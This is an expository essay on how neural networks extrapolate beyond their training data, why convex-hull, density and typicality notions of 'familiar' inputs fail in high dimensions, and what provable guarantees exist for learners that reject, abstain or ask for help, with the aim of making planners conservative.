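The argument from regions does not show where the last straight piece starts, and it could be far past the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a bound on how quickly the predictions straighten for a network with two layers of weights and infinitely many ReLU units, trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the predictions approaches a constant, and at distance *t* it differs from that constant by at most an amount proportional to 1/*t*, so the bound is a tenth as large ten times as far out. In their experiments with finite networks, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

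Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the example of a network that learns *x*² from points between −3 and 3. If the network continues along the tangent at *x* = 3, it predicts 6*x* − 9 beyond that point.

| *x* | Truth | Tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 591 |

The error is (*x* − 3)², so it is small just past the edge and then grows without limit.

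For a planner, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose the cook who maximizes the taste of a soup has a true score of 8*s* − *s*² for *s* grams of salt, which peaks at 4 grams, and a network has learned this score only from soups with up to 3 grams. Beyond 3 grams, the learned score follows the tangent at that point, which has a slope of 2, so it keeps rising. At 20 grams the learned score is 49, while the true score is −240. A planner maximizing the learned score would add as much salt as it could.

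Networks with other activation functions make other mistakes. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares three networks trained on the first two years of ground settlement under a load. All three fitted those years to within about 3 millimetres. For year ten, the ReLU network predicted about 290 millimetres, which was 190 too high. The networks with tanh and sigmoid activations, which flatten out for large inputs, levelled off too early. Their typical error after year two was 32 millimetres, against 104 for the ReLU network. It was smaller because real settlement also slows down.

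### When a straight line is correct

Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough data, their infinitely wide network continues a linear function correctly at any distance if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. For two inputs, a square around the origin would do, and in principle the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are enough.

The negative points are necessary because a ReLU network can have different slopes to the left and right of the origin. Xu and colleagues link this to misleading correlations. If every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert, some combinations of features are missing, and the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to the tanks that appeared only on sunny days.

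Most interesting relationships are curved, but a designer can build the curve into the architecture. Xu and colleagues' example is finding the shortest path through a network of roads. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates each junction's distance from the start:

new distance = minimum over neighbours of (neighbour's distance + length of the road between).

The only part that isn't linear is the minimum. Xu and colleagues found that a model with the minimum built in, which only has to learn addition, worked on road networks unlike those in training. A model that instead adds up the contributions from neighbouring points has to learn the minimum from examples, and it did much worse.

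Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict how bodies move under gravity, and gave it the term for the gravitational pull between each pair as well as the masses and positions. The term added no information, since the model could have calculated it from the other inputs, but including it improved the model's predictions for masses and distances absent from the training data.

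### The same data, different continuations

The curve and the straight line both fit the training data, so the data can't rule out either one. For example, adding the unit 7·max(0, *x* − 3) to the network that predicts 51 for 10² raises that prediction to 100. The fit doesn't change, because the unit outputs zero at every training point. Subtracting the unit instead lowers the prediction to 2. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) states as a general proposition that extrapolation needs added assumptions, a point Pfister and Bühlmann also stressed.

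In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) point out that the probability of an answer *y* given an input *x* is *p*(*x*, *y*)/*p*(*x*), which is 0/0 if the training distribution never produces *x*. They trained 100 small networks on just two cases, answering 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. All of them got both cases right, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely. Inputs that the training distribution never produces can therefore lie between the training examples as well as beyond them. When the researchers filled in the gap by adding a little random noise to the training inputs, the networks became much more predictable.

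Two natural candidates can also be nearly impossible to tell apart. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare sin(*x*) with its ninth-order Taylor polynomial,

*x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!.

The sine and the polynomial differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π. At 2π the sine is 0 but the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is about 796.

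Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how reliably any test that uses only data from the training range can choose between two candidates. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the candidates in that range, *n* the number of measurements and σ the noise in each. For at least one of the candidates, the probability that the test picks it when it is correct is at most Φ(√*n* ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With a thousand measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a million measurements, it is close to 100%, which is effectively no restriction. More data can distinguish these two candidates, but not two rules that agree exactly throughout the range.

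In their experiment, which had no noise, a network given *x* was wrong by 156% on average between π and 3π, while the same architecture given sin *x* and cos *x* was wrong by 0.3%. The errors within the training range were equally small. Sin *x* and cos *x* place every *x* on a circle that the training range already covers completely, so even a new *x* falls within the range of the training inputs. The demonstration is slightly unfair, because one of the inputs is the correct output.

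### When the right continuation can be learned

Aguilar and colleagues ran a fairer test using real planets. They trained models on 1,881 planets close to their stars to predict how long a planet takes to orbit, given its distance from its star and the star's mass. They then tested the models on 481 planets further out.

| Inputs | Model | Error on distant planets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 79.0% |
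| Their logarithms | Neural network | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Straight-line fit | 3.8% |

Kepler's third law is a straight line when plotted in logarithms, and the straight-line fit recovered its exponents almost exactly (1.493 and −0.493, where the theory gives 1.5 and −0.5). The network given the same logarithms still failed. From further experiments on repeating patterns, Aguilar and colleagues concluded that correct extrapolation needs a suitable representation, a kind of model that can express the rule in that representation, and enough examples. Those experiments required about 4^*d* examples for *d* inputs, or some 65,000 for eight.

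A nearly correct assumption can pass every test inside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues gave one network the right frequency and another a frequency 10% too low. The second network had a lower error on familiar inputs (0.004 against 0.008) but a much higher error on unfamiliar ones (0.258 against 0.008). The researchers found the right representation in all 300 trials with a sine wave when they chose the one that best predicted a few points just past the edge of the training range, and in 81% when they tested on held-out parts of the range instead. For a system that makes burritos, someone would have to inspect a few that go slightly beyond the approved ones.

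Other work proves that certain structures make unseen combinations predictable. Suppose each row and column of a table has a number, and each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. If the top row is 2 and 6, and 5 is below the 2, the fourth entry must be 15, because the second column is three times the first. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe a new input as a familiar example plus a familiar difference, which turns extrapolation into filling in such a table. If the function being learned has this form and the training data cover enough of the table, the error on new inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the training error.

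Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study a broader family of models, in which conditions such as drug treatments change the hidden factors that produce the observations. Two models that agree under every observed condition can describe the hidden factors differently. Yi and colleagues prove exactly when a translation between the two descriptions also works under a new condition. When it does, the models must agree there too. For example, if each of two drugs adds its own term to the logarithm of the hidden factors' probabilities, and the terms don't interact, then data on each drug alone can determine their combined effect. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows some interactions. Under its assumptions, which include a condition on how noise enters, the training data need only cover each input's range separately.

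Rocha and colleagues make the broadest claim, that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process behind the data. Their positive example is |*x*|, which has one corner. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly and will continue it correctly if the corner lies within the training range. Such a network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but when trained on only three, it does not produce the other forty-seven. The claim is convincing as a condition for being *exactly* right everywhere, but it is less useful in practice, where an approximate answer a little way past the data is often good enough.

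One of their experiments used a pattern of ripples whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Once a model had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions. Groups of ordinary networks answered those questions confidently and wrongly, while measures of distance from the data rated the same questions the most uncertain. A system that based its caution on distance from its training data would avoid the networks' mistakes, but it would also refuse questions it had enough evidence to answer.

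### How far this applies to transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, depart from the assumptions of these theorems in several ways. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. One GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network can grow on both sides if some of its units grow to the left and others to the right. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks on *x*², and 14 of them grew without limit on both sides for this reason.

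The assumption of infinite width matters less, at least for simple networks, since Xu and colleagues saw the same straight lines at many widths and depths. A bigger difference is that transformers contain layer normalization or a close variant. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (2, 4, 6) and (200, 400, 600) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), which removes the hundredfold difference in scale.

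*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer-norm layer keeps an infinitely wide network's average prediction bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without such a layer, the average prediction grows without limit for some training sets. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because other weights can fit the same data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training data, predictions from networks with the layer accounted for about 50% of the variation in the quantity being predicted, compared with 31% for a network without it.

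The theorem about confidence also does not apply to networks with normalization. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the logits after layer normalization stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 100%. But if the gap between two logits can reach 14, confidence can still exceed 99.999%. A bounded prediction can also be wrong, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge, and networks with many inputs often revert to a constant output. If a planner maximizes a bounded score, the options that score closest to the bound may still be bad.

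The theorems also assume that inputs can grow without limit, which images cannot do because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues cut the pixel values of their scaled-up noise images back to the valid range, and ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to nearly all of them. The theorem does not cover this result, but the overconfidence it describes evidently also occurs when inputs are bounded.

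A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so its input can't be multiplied by 100 as a number can. A text can get longer, however, and there are theorems about this case. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a transformer that gives the right answer on *every* text up to a certain length also does so on all longer ones. The idea is that texts up to that length are enough to reveal everything the model and the correct rule can do. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for transformers in general. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, a computable length exists, but it grows exponentially. A list of 50,000 tokens already allows 125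 trillion texts of three tokens, so no training set could include every text up to such a length.

Most unfamiliar inputs to a language model are new combinations of ordinary tokens and not especially long. Neither the scaling theorems nor the length theorems determine what the model will do with them.

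## Whether high-dimensional data has an interior

Advice to stay near the centre of the approved examples assumes that good new examples lie near it too. On a number line, they often do. The approved numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, for example, span a range that includes 7. But even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each red, green and blue value of each pixel. With that many dimensions, nearly all ordinary new examples fall outside the region that the old ones enclose, and the middle of that region can be almost empty.

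### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of examples consists of all their weighted averages, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction anywhere else extrapolation. This differs from extrapolation outside the support of the training distribution, because an input that the distribution can easily produce may still lie outside the hull of the training examples.

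They rely on a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As they state it, when *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost certainly inside if *N* is above it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 10¹³ points.

The first half of the statement holds, but the second half is far too optimistic. For each training point, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to that point. Together the smaller balls cover the whole hull. Each has at most half the big ball's radius, and so at most 1/2^*d* of its volume, which means that the hull of *N* points fills at most *N*/2^*d* of the big ball. In 100 dimensions, 10¹³ points fill less than one part in 10¹⁷, and an even chance of landing inside would take at least 6 ×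 10²⁹ points. (The lower threshold suits a different event, that at least one of the *N* points falls inside the hull of the others.)

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They summarized each image as 512 numbers using ResNet-18, an image network trained on the million or so photographs in ImageNet. They then picked some of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

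| Pictures | Training images | Inside, 10 numbers | Inside, 20 numbers | Inside, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Including more of the 512 numbers can lower these percentages but not raise them, because a point outside the hull in 30 dimensions stays outside when more dimensions are added.

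Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that doesn't necessarily make a new photograph more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. Points on a circle vary in only one way, yet each lies outside the hull of all the others, however closely they are packed. Balestriero and colleagues studied a curve that winds through many dimensions and found that the number of examples needed for their hull to be likely to contain a new point grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

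### Outside the hull and still correct

Image networks classify most test images correctly even though nearly all of them lie outside the hull, so being outside it does not predict failure. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the field needs a better geometrical definition of extrapolation. Their result leaves open whether distance from the training data matters, because a new point on the circle can be outside the hull and still be very close to two training points.

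The earlier paper *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training set. But the farthest was only about 3,500 units away, while the hull is 13,621 units across at its widest. Random points would have been much farther out. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguished moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from leaving that scope altogether, as when a shoe classifier is given scans of liver tumours.

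A model's behavior in the moderate zone still depends on more than the data. In *Over-parameterization* (2022), Yousefzadeh argues that controlling a model's decision boundaries outside the hull requires more parameters than fitting the training set does. The extra parameters also allow infinitely many boundaries there, just as small ReLU networks could extend the same data in different ways.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network uses fewer dimensions than its number of units suggests. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then trained a second network to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct them. With only four or eight numbers, the classifier worked about as well on the reconstructed values as on the originals,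 and nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images in the compressed space.

With sixteen numbers per image, about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than whether the image was inside the hull. An image inside the hull but far from every training image was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside the hull but close to a training image was usually classified correctly.

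The first of these findings depends on the compression. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that common methods of reducing data to fewer dimensions can make points look enclosed when they are not. The second finding is more reliable, because distance also predicted mistakes when measured across the original 128 values. Both findings come from small networks, and all the test images came from the same source as the training images, so they provide little evidence about the strange options a planner might find.

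The convex hull of the training data would make a poor boundary for a conservative concept. A system that stayed inside it would reject almost every ordinary new photograph but accept any blend of training photographs, such as a double exposure of a cat and a truck.

### An empty middle

Suppose each example consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The most central example is all zeros. The squared distance of a draw from that centre is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to √1000, or 31.6. Nearly all draws lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ lies within 25 units of it.

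Yet the probability density is highest at the centre, about 10²¹⁷ times higher than at a typical draw. Density is probability per unit of volume, and there is very little volume near the centre. A ball of radius 25 has about 10⁻¹⁰² of the volume of a ball of radius 31.6. *SCOPED* (2025) gives the general result that almost all the probability lies in a thin shell at radius √*d*.

A biased coin shows the same thing. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences have about 600 heads, because there are so many more sequences of that kind. Information theorists call a sequence of *N* outcomes typical if

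|−(1/*N*) log *p*(*x*₁, …, *x*_*N*) − *H*| ≤ ε,

where *H* is the entropy, the average of −log *p* for a single outcome, and ε is a small tolerance. For this coin *H* is 0.97 bits per toss. A run of all heads comes to 0.74, so it is atypical because it is too probable.

A planner told to find the most probable example would therefore return something that the training distribution almost never produces. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) ran this kind of search by steering diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, towards images of very high density. They got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on how much noise was left when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons. With a model of human faces, blurring a real photograph always raised its likelihood. The model's likelihoods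 also had a 97% correlation with how well an image compresses, so the most probable images under the model contained the least detail. Karczewski and colleagues concluded that image generators should avoid the regions of highest density as well as the lowest.

### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

A common proposal for catching unfamiliar inputs was to train a model of the density of the training data and refuse any input where that density was low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this by training a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

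| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | 3.39 |
| New photographs of the same kinds | 3.46 |
| House numbers from another collection | 2.39 |

Glow's densities for the two sets of pictures differed by one bit in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it assigned the house numbers a density around 2³⁰⁰⁰ times higher than its own training data. A filter that rejected low-density inputs would therefore reject the pictures of animals from the training data before it rejected the house numbers. The researchers found similar reversals with two other kinds of generative model, and when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to the animals.

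After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, yet it never generates house numbers. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how both can be true. If data vary in only a few dimensions, the region around them can have very high density but so little volume that it contains almost no probability, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

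In response, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that flags inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. It averages −log *p* over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average over the training set. If the difference is larger than nearly all those found in batches of held-out familiar data, the test flags the whole batch. With the CIFAR-10 model, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. But with a Glow model of celebrities' faces, it could not pick out CIFAR photographs at all, because the two sets had almost the same likelihoods. The need for batches also makes the test awkward for a system that handles one item at a time.

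*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) points out that the test is limited because it reduces each batch to a single number. In the Gaussian example, a point whose first number is 31.6 and whose other 999 numbers are zero lies at the typical distance from the centre. It therefore passes the test, although the chance of drawing a number that large is below 10⁻²¹⁸. A planner searching the shell for a high score could find this point, even though random draws would in practice never produce it.

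*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that it is hard to extend the typical set beyond simple distributions so that nearly all draws still fall inside it. The test may not be worth using outside images either. According to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), the reversal is rare in tables of measurements, where plain likelihood did better overall.

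### Density depends on the description

Better density models would not remove the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the objects. Suppose a factory makes cubes whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. Every size has the same density when measured by side length, but when measured by volume, the smallest cubes have nine times the density of the largest, because the large ones are spread over a wider range of volumes. The cubes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data alone which size is unusual.

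Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, any continuous distribution has some choice of coordinates in which every input has the same density and is equally typical. Anyone who uses a density or typicality test is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that their coordinates are the right ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a detector needs the ratio between an input's density under the unfamiliar source and its density under the familiar one. This ratio does not depend on the coordinates, but computing it requires knowing the unfamiliar source. In one of their examples, the familiar numbers follow a bell curve around 0, and the unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same density. The ratio is about 7.4 at 2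 and 0.0025 at −2, so 2 probably came from the unfamiliar source and −2 almost certainly did not.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density alone is the best possible guide to whether an input is unfamiliar if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. But whether inputs are spread evenly depends on how they are represented, and density has worked better on the internal features of large pretrained networks than on raw pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that density on such features comes close to the leading methods, except when the features come from convolutional networks, an older design.

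### Other meanings of "inside"

The definitions that researchers use in place of the hull each require something that the training examples do not supply.

| Meaning | An input is inside if … | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Support | the training source could produce it | Knowledge of the source |
| Density | its density is above some threshold | An accurate density model and a choice of coordinates |
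| Typicality | its log-density is close to the average | The same, and usually a batch of inputs |
| Feature distance | a network represents it much as it represents some training example | Features that register the differences that matter |
| Agreement | the rules that fit the training data give it the same answer | A suitable set of rules to compare |

Support works well for the machine that draws whole numbers from 1 to 30, because the range is known in advance. But random noise in a camera's sensor could in principle produce any arrangement of pixels, so almost every possible image is within the support.

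Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence supports using feature distance, at least for familiar kinds of input, but it can fail on new kinds. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then gave it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats, and a standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, just as the burrito examples did not require a classifier to represent poison. Even when a network's features capture the relevant difference, hundreds of irrelevant differences may obscure it. Choosing the features that best distinguished one set of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones made detection worse on other sets.

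A cautious system needs to determine whether the examples have settled the answer, and agreement between rules comes closest to showing this. Agreement also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since two rules that agree about a cube agree whether it's described by its side length or its volume. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes a way to check for agreement using one network, by making many small changes to its weights and seeing whether its answers to an input conflict. Good versions of this method need a lot of computation, which the thesis tries to reduce.

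The harder problem is choosing which rules to compare. The rules that fit the seven answers in the guessing game disagree about every number nobody asked about, so a system that required all of them to agree could never accept anything new. With too few rules, the system may find agreement where it shouldn't, as when every hypothesis about burritos allows botulinum. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate. A network trained on unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks could become certain how to sort those three, and just as certain about a picture of something else.

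### What counts as familiar text?

All of these definitions are harder to apply to language models. No training set can include every possible text, so most prompts longer than a few words are new, and a prompt can't count as unfamiliar just because it is new. Checking whether a prompt falls within the support of the training distribution doesn't help either, because the web contains typing errors, invented words and random strings, and almost any text could appear there.

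It is also unclear which distribution to use. Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text, then on sample conversations, and then on its own answers after people or other models have scored them. Users' prompts follow another distribution, which changes as people find new uses for the model.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines "extrapolation uncertainty" as the worst that any model of a given kind could do on a text at most δ away from the training support, if the model is perfect on the support itself. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and never decreases as δ increases. The definition is exact, but using it requires a measure of distance between texts. If the measure counts changed words, "take two tablets" is one word away from "take twenty tablets", while a faithful translation into Finnish is very far away. If the measure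 uses a network's features instead, it depends on what that network learned.

A model may answer correctly even when a text comes from a different source than its training data. Li and colleagues trained BART, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentence pairs from two other collections. Detectors based on its confidence classified more than 90% of the new pairs as familiar. But one of the collections has the same task as the training data, with sentences from a different source, so some of BART's confidence there may have been justified.

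## Guarantees for systems that keep to familiar cases or ask for help

A system can avoid mistakes on unfamiliar cases by rejecting them, declining to answer or asking a person. Mathematicians have proved that each of these works under certain assumptions. The proofs also quantify the drawback, which is usually that the system loses a share of the good options, has to ask a number of questions, or both.

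### The tightest rectangle

Suppose a burrito recipe has only two measurements, grams of filling and grams of salt. A recipe is acceptable if each amount falls between its own lower and upper limits, so the acceptable recipes form a rectangle. The learner doesn't know the limits. It gets sample recipes, each marked good or bad, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the good ones.

This rectangle cannot contain a bad recipe. The true rectangle contains every good sample, so it also contains the smallest rectangle around them. The learner's only mistakes are to reject good recipes near the true edges, and a textbook argument limits how often that happens. Mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough for a new recipe to land in it with probability ε/4. If at least one sample lands in each strip, the learner wrongly rejects at most a share ε of new recipes.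 The chance that *m* samples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*/4), so the chance that they miss any of the four is at most 4e^(−ε*m*/4). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

*m* ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 176 examples, which give the learner at least a 95% chance of drawing a rectangle that wrongly rejects at most 10% of new recipes.

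The 10% figure holds only for recipes from the same source as the samples. After a distribution shift, the learner might reject every good recipe. But it would still never accept a bad one, even if a planner searched the rectangle for its most extreme recipe, which is the protection a conservative concept is meant to provide. The rectangle also excludes poisoned recipes, as long as toxin is measured. If toxin is a third measurement and no good sample contains any, the rectangle has zero thickness in that direction and excludes any recipe with even a trace.

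Each extra measurement also requires fairly few extra examples. With *d* measurements, the rectangle has 2*d* sides, and the formula becomes (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ). For the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, the formula gives about 720,000 examples.

The weak point is the assumption that the acceptable recipes form a rectangle. If they formed a disc, the tightest rectangle around many good samples would be close to the square that encloses the disc. About 21% of that square lies outside the disc, in the corners, where a planner looking for extremes would choose its recipes.

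Allowing concepts to take more shapes can make a cautious learner useless. In the guessing game, the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 were instances. If the concept has to be an unbroken run of odd numbers, the learner can safely accept every odd number from 3 to 19. If the run may have one gap, any untested odd number in that range might fall in it, so a learner that must never accept a false instance can accept only the original four.

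### Answering only when the rules agree

A learner that can ask questions can avoid this problem. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps a list of candidate rules and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer, and deletes the rules that gave a wrong one.

The four rules from the guessing game were "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". If the person has the primes from 3 to 19 in mind, the game might continue like this.

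| New number | Surviving rules | Learner's response | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All say no | Answers no | 4 |
| 9 | Two say yes, two say no | Asks, and learns that it is not an instance | 2 |
| 21 | Both say no | Answers no | 2 |
| 7 | One says yes, one says no | Asks, and learns that it is an instance | 1 |

From then on the learner answers everything correctly. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a list of *k* rules leads to at most *k* − 1 questions and no wrong answers. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the numbers. This is why Taylor and colleagues cited KWIK as a precedent for the guarantee they wanted, that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes. They thought that conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, fell short. It needs new cases to resemble old ones, and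 a 5% error rate is too high when one error could be disastrous.

A KWIK learner can answer a case far from its examples if every rule that fits those examples gives the same answer. Suppose a price is a fixed amount per apple plus a fixed amount per pear. After learning that one apple costs 2 and one pear costs 3, the learner can price 1,000 of each at 5,000, because only one rule of this form fits both examples. A system that refused all cases far from its examples would not give a price here.

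*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, describes a version of the game for uncertain answers. The learner estimates the probability that a person would call a picture a cat, and it loses if its estimate is off by more than ε. If it declines to answer, it sees one person's verdict, which is like one toss of a biased coin. The learner can still win with high probability when the candidates are a small finite set or linear rules with few inputs.

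According to the talk, the method's main limits are that the true rule has to be on the list and that real situations are usually more complicated than any rule on it. If the person in the guessing game had been thinking of all primes, the learner would have ended with the same single rule and confidently rejected 23.

A longer list makes this less likely but leads to more questions. A learner that considered every rule fitting the original seven answers would have to ask about each of the other twenty-three numbers up to 30. Also, efficient methods exist only for simple families of rules, not for anything like a large neural network.

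The talk suggests a weaker assumption, a "grain of truth". The system's prior *Q* over possible rules may be wrong, but the assumption is that some better prior *P* satisfies *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*. Any disaster that depends on which rule is true is then at most *k* times as likely under *P* as under *Q*. With *k* = 100, a system that keeps its estimated risk under *Q* below one in a million keeps the risk under *P* below one in ten thousand. Early results suggested that systems could do well on some classification tasks this way, though the work was unfinished.

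### Declining to answer, whatever the input

Often nobody is available to answer a classifier's questions, so its only alternative to predicting is to abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved guarantees for such classifiers when the test inputs may come from anywhere, including from an adversary who knows the method.

Their learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It first fits a classifier to the training examples, then looks for another that agrees with the first on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. Suppose the training numbers run from 1 to 30 and the test batch runs from 31 to 60. The classifiers "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers up to 30" disagree about the fifteen odd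 numbers in the test batch, so the learner abstains on those. If these are the only candidates, it answers "no" for the fifteen even numbers, because both classifiers exclude them.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the family of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Ranges on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can sort two points in all four ways but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. For a family with VC dimension *d*, and *n* examples of each kind, the learner gets at most roughly √(*d*/*n*) of the test batch wrong and abstains on at most roughly the same share of inputs from the training distribution, ignoring constants and logarithms. With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, each share would be about 1%.

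The result cannot limit how often the learner abstains on unfamiliar inputs, because the learner has to abstain on all of them if every test input lies where the surviving rules disagree. The result also assumes that the correct answers follow some rule in the family.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke and colleagues studied a learner that receives inputs one at a time, where an adversary can insert strange inputs among the ordinary ones. The learner can abstain on the inserted inputs without penalty. If it knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, its number of errors depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, as it would without the adversary. For a learner that does not know the distribution, they could give a method only for families with a VC dimension of 1. The general guarantee therefore relies on knowing how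 ordinary inputs are distributed, even though abstaining on strange ones carries no penalty.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

A planner creates its own unfamiliar inputs by searching for them. Jessica Taylor proposed limiting this search with a quantilizer, which starts from a reference policy, a trusted or existing way of choosing actions, such as what people would usually do. The quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how often the reference policy would take them.

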